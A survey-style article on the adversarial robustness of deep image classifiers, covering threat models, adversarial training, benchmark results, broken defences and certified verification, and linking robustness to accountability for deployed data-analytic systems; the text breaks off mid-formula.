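# Open problems in the adversarial robustness of deep learning, and what robust models could do for accountable data-analytic systems

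## What are adversarial robustness and accountability?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most research on it concerns deep learning, the branch of machine learning that builds models called neural networks from many layers of simple functions and fits them to data. These networks recognise images and speech well, and engineers use them in driving systems, face recognition and malware detection. But a change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer.

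Accountability, an older idea from law and public administration, is the duty of an identifiable party to explain and justify a system's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. It is connected to adversarial robustness wherever an organisation uses a model to score, sort or flag people and events, because someone has to answer for what the model does, including when an outsider has tampered with its input.

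### Adversarial examples

Two groups found the weakness independently. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees, traces its systematic study to Biggio and colleagues, who approached it as a security question. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues, who were working on image recognition, found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an imperceptible perturbation to an image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. They had expected the network to ignore such changes, which are too small to turn one object into another. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled networks with a different number of layers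 or different training data, so the weakness was not limited to one badly trained network.

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is an animal photograph. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and a copy that looks identical to the human eye but gets a different label.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), notes that most networks in practical use withstand a great deal of random noise, but that for virtually any input, a very small step in some direction changes the network's answer. An attacker has to find that direction.

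An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The limits are the most important part of this definition, because without them an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

Researchers set out the limits in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence.

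Attackers differ in their goals and in what they know about the system. One attacker may be content with any error, while another wants a specific one, such as a malware detector passing a malicious program as harmless. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the old cryptographic principle that a mechanism should stay secure even after its design leaks.

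What an attacker may change depends partly on when the attack happens. NIST separates poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself, from evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a finished model. Adversarial examples belong to evasion. Most research on evasion limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single number in the input changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. For images, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

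With a distance d and a budget in hand, robustness at a single input has an exact definition. A classifier f is robust at x with budget ε when

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Brau and colleagues stress that this condition concerns only stability. A model that is wrong about x still satisfies it if it gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood.

An invented example, far simpler than any real model, shows how the definition works. Suppose a payment firm flags a transaction as suspicious whenever the score 2a − b − 0.5 is above zero, where a is the payment amount and b is the account age, both on some common scale. A fraudulent payment with a = 1 and b = 0.6 scores 2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the firm flags it. How much must the fraudster change these values to avoid being flagged?

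Under the L-infinity norm, the fraudster may change both numbers by up to ε. Lowering a by ε and raising b by ε cuts the score the most, by 2ε + ε = 3ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.9/3 = 0.3, where the payment is at (0.7, 0.9). The L2 norm instead limits the straight-line distance the payment moves. The score then falls fastest when a falls twice as much as b rises, in proportion to the weights 2 and −1. Each unit of distance cuts the score by √(2² + 1²) = 2.236, so the flag disappears at a distance of 0.9/2.236 = 0.40, near (0.64, 0.78).

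So the same model at the same input has a radius of 0.3 in L-infinity and 0.40 in L2, and a robustness figure means little without its norm. A firm that advertised "robust to changes of 0.35" would be right in L2 but wrong in L-infinity, where the point (0.65, 0.95) gives a score of −0.15.

Linear classifiers, like deep networks, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A linear example also shows why random noise is so much weaker than an attack. If a linear score has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, an attacker who pushes every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by 10ε. If a coin toss decides the direction of each push, most of the pushes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.32ε, roughly a thirtieth as far.

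Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network has no simple formula for the boundary between its classes, so one cannot calculate the radius directly from the weights. One can instead search for a harmful change to the input or try to prove that none exists.

Norm budgets are also a crude model of real attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a malware writer needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the edit small. They defend the norms as a minimum, since a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. In the payment example, the budget treats a smaller payment and an older account as equally easy to arrange, although they are not.

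### Training against the attack

The most influential way of building robust networks makes the attack part of the training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to minimise its average loss L, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

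minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, δ is one such change, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the outer problem had a solution with a loss near zero, no allowed attack could succeed, whatever method the attacker used.

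Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent for the inner problem. The method starts from a random point within the budget around the input and computes the gradient, which shows the direction in which to change each number to raise the loss. It moves each number a small step in that direction. If the result is outside the allowed region, the method projects it back to the nearest allowed point. Then it repeats. In the payment example, with an L-infinity budget of 0.35, steps of 0.1 and, for simplicity, a start at the original point, three steps lead to (0.7, 0.9), where the score is zero. A fourth would reach (0.6, 1.0), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.65, 0.95), where the payment is no longer flagged. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one large step.

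Adversarial training runs this search on the training inputs and updates the network on the altered versions in place of the originals.

A deep network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a search of this kind can stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR10), though later models have scored higher.

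Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because its search may miss the worst change to an input. The training can make a network much harder to fool, but it doesn't prove anything about the network's robustness.

### Measuring robustness from both sides

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, is easy to measure. True robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under every allowed change. Carlini and colleagues note that computing such worst-case quantities exactly is usually intractable. Sampling a few hundred cases gives a decent estimate of an average, but no amount of sampling reliably finds a worst case.

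Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on true robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. It is an upper bound because a better attack might cause more errors. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof, called a certificate, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. It is a lower bound because a proof method can fail on an input that is in fact stable.

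Suppose a tester puts 100 inputs through both procedures (the numbers are made up).

| What happens to the input | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The model gets it wrong before any change | 10 |
| The model gets it right, and an attack breaks it | 30 |
| No attack breaks it, and no proof succeeds | 15 |
| A proof succeeds | 45 |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 60% and certified robust accuracy is 45%. True robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%, because 15 inputs remain undecided. Stronger attacks would narrow this range from above, and better proofs from below.

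The upper figure is less trustworthy than the lower, because it depends on how hard the tester tried. Some defences distort the gradients that attacks rely on, so a standard attack fails even though harmful changes are as common as before. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. They report that other researchers quickly broke most of the defences published up to 2019.

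### Who answers for a data-analytic system

A data-analytic system is a deployed pipeline that turns data into scores, classes or alerts on which people act. The payment firm's fraud filter is one if an employee freezes the accounts it flags. Other examples are a hospital program that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, based on likelihood of disease, and a monitor that raises an alarm over suspicious network traffic. Besides the model, the system includes the people who supplied the data, those who trained the model, those who chose the threshold, and the operator, which is the organisation that deployed the system.

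Discussions of accountability usually start from a definition by Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrowed it to a social relation in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these parts are required. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting the affected people in advance is not enough either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct.

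Applied to the fraud filter, the definition yields four things to settle.

When many people contributed to an outcome, outsiders can hardly tell who did what, and so who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands". Courts and regulators often get round it by holding the whole organisation to account, which here means the operator.

Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums to which someone can be accountable. For a customer with a frozen account, the likely forums are an ombudsman, a financial supervisor or a court.

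Bovens does not specify the standard by which a forum should judge conduct. Each forum applies its own criteria. A court considers legality and a professional body considers good practice, so one operator may face several conflicting tests. Operators' legal duties are one source of these standards.

For Bovens, accountability requires only that consequences be possible, and informal ones count. An ombudsman who cannot impose fines may still secure redress.

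Bovens was writing about European public authorities, and several later authors have applied his scheme to algorithms. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats developers and operators as the actors and regulators as the forum, and adds the public as a third party, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. Cooper and colleagues, in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), argue that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines the logs and other records that an operator needs to construct an account. In all of these versions, only people and organisations can be accountable, so making a network robust does not make it accountable.

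### From robustness to accountability

Ruan, Yi and Huang connected the two subjects in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning* (2021), a tutorial for data-mining researchers. In the abstract, they promise to summarise research directions on robustness and "its potential benefits to enable accountable and trustworthy" data-analytic systems. Their examples of systems that need robustness are health data analytics, malware detection and automatic disease diagnosis. The written tutorial covers attacks, defences and verification, but it does not return to accountability, either to define it or to argue that robustness would enable it. There seem to be three ways to make that argument.

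Robust models might suffer fewer induced failures. If small changes no longer fool the fraud filter, its operator has fewer wrongly cleared payments to answer for. Robustness could also reduce accidental failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a determined attacker might find it directly. If the attacker fails, that is strong evidence that the system will not fail by chance either. These gains improve the operator's conduct but do not change the operator's duty to answer for it. A very reliable filter whose operator owes nobody an explanation is still unaccountable. Scaramuzza (2025), in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems*, surveyed the developers of a chatbot at a European technology laboratory, who had learned that robustness alone does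 not guarantee responsible and accountable deployment. The survey covered only a handful of people on one project, but the definition of accountability supports the same conclusion.

Robust models might also give explanations that a forum can check. In the toy filter, the amount counts twice as much as the account's age, and an ombudsman can confirm this by hand. A deep network has millions of weights and no comparably simple explanation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the internal representations of robust networks are closer to human intuitions, and they add that this would ease concerns about trust if confirmed. Even then, the operator would have to explain its own decisions, such as why it set the threshold where it did and why it froze the account before anyone had reviewed it.

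The remaining argument rests on claims that others can test, and it fits Bovens's definition most closely. A single counterexample would refute the claim "No L-infinity change of up to 0.25 removes the flag from this payment", whereas a forum cannot test "Our system is secure". Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that a research claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. With a threat model that specifies a norm and a budget, a supervisor could compare an operator's claim with a standard, test it, and attach consequences to the result. There is reason for someone other than the operator to run the test, because many of the researchers who published defences that were later broken had tested them in good faith.

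## How robust are the best models when they are attacked?

On the field's most popular test, the best image classifier gets about 94% of photographs right without an attack and about 74% right under attack. The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, a set of public leaderboards for these scores. In April 2026, the top entry on its CIFAR-10 board was a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images before any attack (a clean accuracy of 93.68%) and another 1,997 under attack (an empirical robust accuracy of 73.71%).

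An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best score therefore rose by about 30 points between 2018 and 2024, but it had risen no further by May 2026, when the benchmark's list of models still had the same leader.

### The standard attack

These scores come mainly from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One aims to increase the usual training loss, and the other to close the gap between the correct class's score and the scores of other classes. A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps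 the changes that bring the model closer to an error. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues attack a robust network from 2019 on 50 images, 46 of which it classifies correctly before any attack. Plain projected gradient descent leaves 29 correct, or 58%. The first attack in AutoAttack breaks 19 of the 46, and the second breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 correct, or 52%. Using only the plain attack would therefore have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by six percentage points.

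A model's accuracy under attack depends at least as much on the perturbation budget as on the choice of attack. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) tested a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at a range of budgets. Its accuracy was 84.59% without an attack, 68.88% at 4/255, 49.12% at 8/255 and 11.97% at 16/255. The same kind of network with ordinary training fell to 49.09% at 1/255 and to zero at 4/255.

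Models score lower on harder data sets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, and the best model on its RobustBench leaderboard, from 2023, classifies 42.66% of images correctly under attack. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, and researchers usually test it with half the perturbation budget. The best unmodified ImageNet model that Amini and colleagues report reaches 59.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averages the AutoAttack scores of the adversarially trained models in RobustBench, and these averages are well below the records.

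| Data set and L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy of the best model | Robust accuracy of the best model | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 53.44% (98 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.12% (38 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.92% | 59.56% | 46.69% (30 models) |

ImageNet's lead over CIFAR-100 doesn't mean that it is the easier problem, since the attacker there has only half as much room.

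At least one later result is higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 (74.94% in their detailed table) and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Neither result was on the RobustBench boards in April 2026, and both were tested only with AutoAttack. The results are plausible because the method is ordinary adversarial training of a standard network, with no extra component that might confuse an attack. But the lead over Bartoldson and colleagues on CIFAR-10 is little more than one percentage point, and a better attack could remove it.

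### What raised the scores

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better on the images they trained on than on new ones. One leading CIFAR-10 network that Amini and colleagues examined correctly classified 93.44% of its training images under a gradient attack but only 73.87% of the test images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and theoretical work on simple models suggests that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. To provide more examples, researchers have used synthetic images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

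Wu and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic data directly by training the same vision transformer several times and varying only the share of synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images alone, 71.29% with an even mix, and 73.77% with nine synthetic images to every real one. Synthetic images alone gave 73.56%. These robust accuracies come from a single attack that is weaker than AutoAttack, so they are comparable only with one another. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% with real images alone to 94.40% at the best mix.

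The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a large network trained with 100 million images from an early diffusion model has 66.10% accuracy under attack. A network of the same design trained with half as many images from a better diffusion model reaches 70.69%.

Model size and training time account for some of the rest. When Wu and colleagues increased their network from 85 million to 302 million parameters, robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training the smaller network three times as long raised it slightly more, to 72.52%. The record of 74.97% came from the larger network with five times the original training time.

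### A plateau near 90%

If more images and larger networks help, would enough of both solve the problem? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources that went into it. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came in seven grades of quality. All the networks were WideResNets, a common kind of image network with unusually wide layers. The main version of the formula is

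L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

Here L is the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the other values from their results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become.

B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The researchers measure quality with FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. E is 0.56 with one of the better generators they used and would be 0.48 with a perfect one. Even that lower floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of only about 90%.

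The formula also gives the amount of computation needed to approach the plateau. A training run takes roughly 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. The multiplier is large partly because every training image has to be attacked first. The largest network in the study, trained on 100 million images, needs about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the record model took more than 10²¹. Coming close to the plateau would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many as the record model. Bartoldson and colleagues equate this to running 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years.

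Within the range of the experiments, the formula accurately predicted the losses for two grades of synthetic image that the researchers had left out when fitting it. They also used it to find a more efficient way to train. Their network of 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of training computation. According to the formula, a hundredfold increase in computation calls for about nine times the parameters and eleven times the images.

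The plateau is far outside that range, so the estimate of 10³⁰ extends the curve across nine powers of ten where nobody has trained a model. A second version of the formula puts the lowest floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48. The law also describes only one family of networks on one data set. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues scored higher than the record WideResNet with fewer parameters, fewer distinct synthetic images and images of slightly lower quality, so a different design can shift the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better training methods and designs because computation alone would be impractical, and this conclusion is safer than their estimates of the computation required or the floor.

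### Attacked images that no longer show their label

The budget is meant to keep changes too small to alter what an image shows, so a good enough classifier should get every clear image right. A ceiling below 100% therefore seems odd at first. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that attacks within the budget were altering what images show, so they examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack.

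Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the attacked versions and marked each answer as confident or not. The people then classified the originals. On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right, and each did much worse on these than on the originals. If they would also have recognised the 7,371 images the model got right, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau in the scaling law.

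The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly or if one did so confidently. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some of these no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network because the attack had created a recognisable object of another class. One attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people, yet the benchmark still accepts only "horse" as correct.

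So a network can be marked wrong for describing an altered image correctly. Without the 727 invalid images, the best model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimate for people rises to 96.46%, leaving a gap of 17 points. The model still misclassifies about one in five valid images.

The study was small, and its three participants all belonged to the research team. Their agreement with the scaling law is suggestive but may be partly due to chance. By the stricter count, only about 7% of the test images are invalid, which would put the ceiling nearer 93% than 90%. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them. The finding still matters for anyone who sets a pass mark, because a requirement of 100% would be impossible to meet at 8/255 on images this small, and somebody has to check that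 the altered inputs still match their labels.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Invalid images make a model look less robust than it is, but a more common fault is gradient masking, a distortion of gradients that makes the model look more robust than it is.

This can happen to the payment filter if the firm rounds the amount and the account age to the nearest tenth before it calculates the score 2a − b − 0.5. A tiny change in either number then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The fraudulent payment at (1, 0.6) can still escape the flag if it is changed to (0.6, 1.0), but a tester might conclude from the failed attack that it is safe. An attacker can find the change just by ignoring the rounding, taking the direction from the plain formula, and trying the result on the real filter.

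RobustBench has entry rules to keep out such defences. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, behave deterministically and not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an input. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often only hinder the attack, unless they come with a proof. They also invite adaptive attacks, and the leaderboards list both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

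MeanSparse, the method of Amini and colleagues, shows why the extra column is needed. It takes a finished, adversarially trained network and adds a step before each activation function, the simple non-linear function that follows a layer. This step replaces any value close to its average over the training data with that average and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little useful information but give an attacker something to exploit. MeanSparse raised the record CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

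Near the average, however, the added step is flat, like the rounding in the payment filter. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that it masks gradients, and they tested for the consequences on a small network. MeanSparse still improved robustness under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and under their own adaptive attack, which favoured changes that the added step could not block. Under the adaptive attack, the network's accuracy was 53.56% with MeanSparse and 51.56% without it.

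A different adaptive attack reversed the result. It runs the real network forwards, but when it computes the gradient it replaces the flat step with a smooth substitute. RobustBench gives these figures for three models:

| Network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
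| CIFAR-100, record model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain became a small loss. The 62.12% claimed for MeanSparse on ImageNet comes from AutoAttack, which overstated the robustness of the other three models, so 59.56% is the safer figure to quote. In July 2026, Bunzel ranked models by their AutoAttack scores and still named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. A supervisor who accepted an AutoAttack score as evidence could make the same mistake.

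### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

MeanSparse lost about two points on the record CIFAR-10 model, but other defences have lost nearly all their reported robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested a method by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that needed no adversarial training. The method makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network and combines them by a rule called CrossMax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported high robustness under AutoAttack. They also noted that cat-like features appeared when an attack pushed a blank image towards the class "cat", a property that researchers had seen in robust models.

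Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the original test could have worked. They plotted the loss around an input and found a surface so full of spikes that a gradient search would get stuck. They then applied other researchers' check, which retrains the network's last layer so that every input is sure to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples.

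They went on to build a stronger attack in stages, using the inventors' code and 100 test images:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, designed on a copy that takes a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
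| The same, with further adjustments to the steps and the loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while designing the attack, which shows that CrossMax made adversarial examples harder to find but did not eliminate them. A hundred images is a small sample, but a fall of 50 points is far too large to be sampling error. The cat-like features were not evidence of robustness, although many robust networks have them.

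In the first version of the re-test report, a programming error let the attack make changes ten times larger than the budget allowed, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Fort found the error, and for the corrected version Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence. Anyone with such files can repeat the check without trusting the attacker's code.

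Brau and colleagues describe the same pattern for defences that transform inputs, remove noise or try to detect attacks. Adversarial training has held up much better, which is why it dominates the leaderboards.

### Automating the re-test

Zhang and colleagues broke the defence using existing techniques. They think breaking a defence now mainly involves applying known methods rigorously until one works or all have failed. Such work is a good candidate for automation.

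Part of this testing can already run without an expert. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a program that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to have gradient masking, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be between 64% and 100%. The program also has a quick screening measure that ranked ten models in much the same order as AutoAttack in about a thirtieth of the time. However, this agreement doesn't show that the measure is accurate where AutoAttack is wrong.

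Designing an attack for an unfamiliar defence is harder, because the tester has to read the code, work out which part spoils the gradient and find a way round it. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether AI agents built on language models can do this unaided. Agents have improved so quickly since then that their 2025 scores are a poor guide to what they can do now. A supervisor can easily confirm any attack they find by measuring the change, looking at the altered image and running the model on it. If they find none, a successful attack may still exist, so the result is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

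## How can a model's robustness be proved?

A proof of robustness, called a certificate, has to cover every allowed change to an input, including changes that no attack has tried. Suppose a deep network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin over a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. The prediction is stable if the margin over every rival stays above zero for all allowed inputs. Finding the smallest margin exactly usually takes too much computation, so most methods calculate a lower bound, a number that the margin cannot fall below. If the bound is positive for every rival, the prediction is proved stable, but a negative bound can mean either that the network is unstable or that the bound is too loose.

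There are three main ways to get a useful bound. A verifier can track the allowed inputs through the network layer by layer. A designer can build the network so that small changes to the input cannot change its scores much. Or an operator can add random noise to the input many times and take a vote among the model's predictions.

### Tracking the inputs through the network

Most of the networks in this work use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A toy network with one input and two ReLU neurons shows how the bounds work:

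y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Let y be the margin, let the original input be x = 0, and let the budget be 0.5, so that x can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A verifier has to prove that y > 0.25 throughout this range without trying every x. The claim is true, since the lowest value of y is 0.5, at x = −0.5.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each number in the network. Here x + 1 is between 0.5 and 1.5, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and ReLU(x) is between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the upper bound on ReLU(x) from the lower bound on ReLU(x + 1) gives y ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it combines the lowest value of the first term, at x = −0.5, with the highest value of the second, at x = 0.5, and x cannot have both values at once.

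Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, set out what happens to a neuron whose input z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the neuron simply outputs z. If u is at most zero, it outputs zero. If z can have either sign, the neuron is called unstable, and the method encloses its bent graph between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

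In the toy network, ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 throughout. ReLU(x) is unstable, with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so it is at most 0.5x + 0.25. Therefore

y ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75.

The right-hand side is lowest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.5. That proves the claim.

To bound a deep network's output, the CROWN method works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's neurons with lines until the bound is a linear function of the input. The minimum of that function over a norm budget has a simple formula, as it did for the payment filter.

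### Splitting a proof into cases

Lines are not always tight enough. Take a second toy network, with the same range for x:

y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.2.

This y never falls below 0.2, but both neurons are unstable. Using the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second gives

y ≥ (2α − 0.5)x − 0.05.

With α = 0, the bound is −0.30. A verifier can raise the bound by adjusting α, but the best choice, α = 0.25, gives only −0.05, so the proof fails.

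Branch and bound solves the problem by splitting it at an unstable neuron. If x is at least zero, then y = 2x − x + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. If x is negative, both neurons output zero and y = 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the claim holds. On a larger network, the verifier calculates a bound for each case, sets aside the cases it has proved, and splits the others at another unstable neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case, so no looseness is left. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time, while an incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true claim.

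The number of cases can double with every split, so 30 unstable neurons could produce more than a billion. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Verifiers therefore rely on choosing good splits and bounding each case quickly.

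Fast bounding methods used to be unable to use the condition that defines a case. In the case x ≥ 0, the lowest value of x is 0, but a method that considers only the original range returns −0.5. Linear-programming solvers can use these conditions, but they are slow and run poorly on graphics processors. In this case, β-CROWN, a method by Wang and colleagues, subtracts βx from the quantity it is bounding. Since x is not negative, this can only lower the result when β is zero or more, so every such β gives a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound on x is x − x = 0, which is exact. The verifier tunes the multipliers β together with the slopes α. On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

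The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques with others that tighten the bounds further. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verifier came first of 13 tools in the field's annual contest, with 2,344.0 points against 2,278.6 for the runner-up. In the main track it settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

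Some of these problems don't use a norm budget. One set concerns questions to medical chatbots. For each sentence, the verifier must determine whether a small classifier assigns the same class to every point in the smallest box containing the numerical representations of the sentence's reworded versions. Another set concerns networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The contest now allows just under two minutes per property.

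Larger image classifiers can still take too long to verify, even when their designers have trained them to make verification easier. On six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each. On the worst of the six, it left 14.33% undecided.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Bounds on an ordinarily trained network are usually too loose to prove anything useful, so researchers change how the network is trained. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training in its original form minimises an upper bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the main methods, which all rely on interval bound propagation (IBP).

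In plain IBP training, the program sends the whole box of allowed inputs through the network and finds a lower bound on each margin. It then calculates the loss as if the network had produced those margins. This verified loss, L_ver, is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. The program minimises

κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver,

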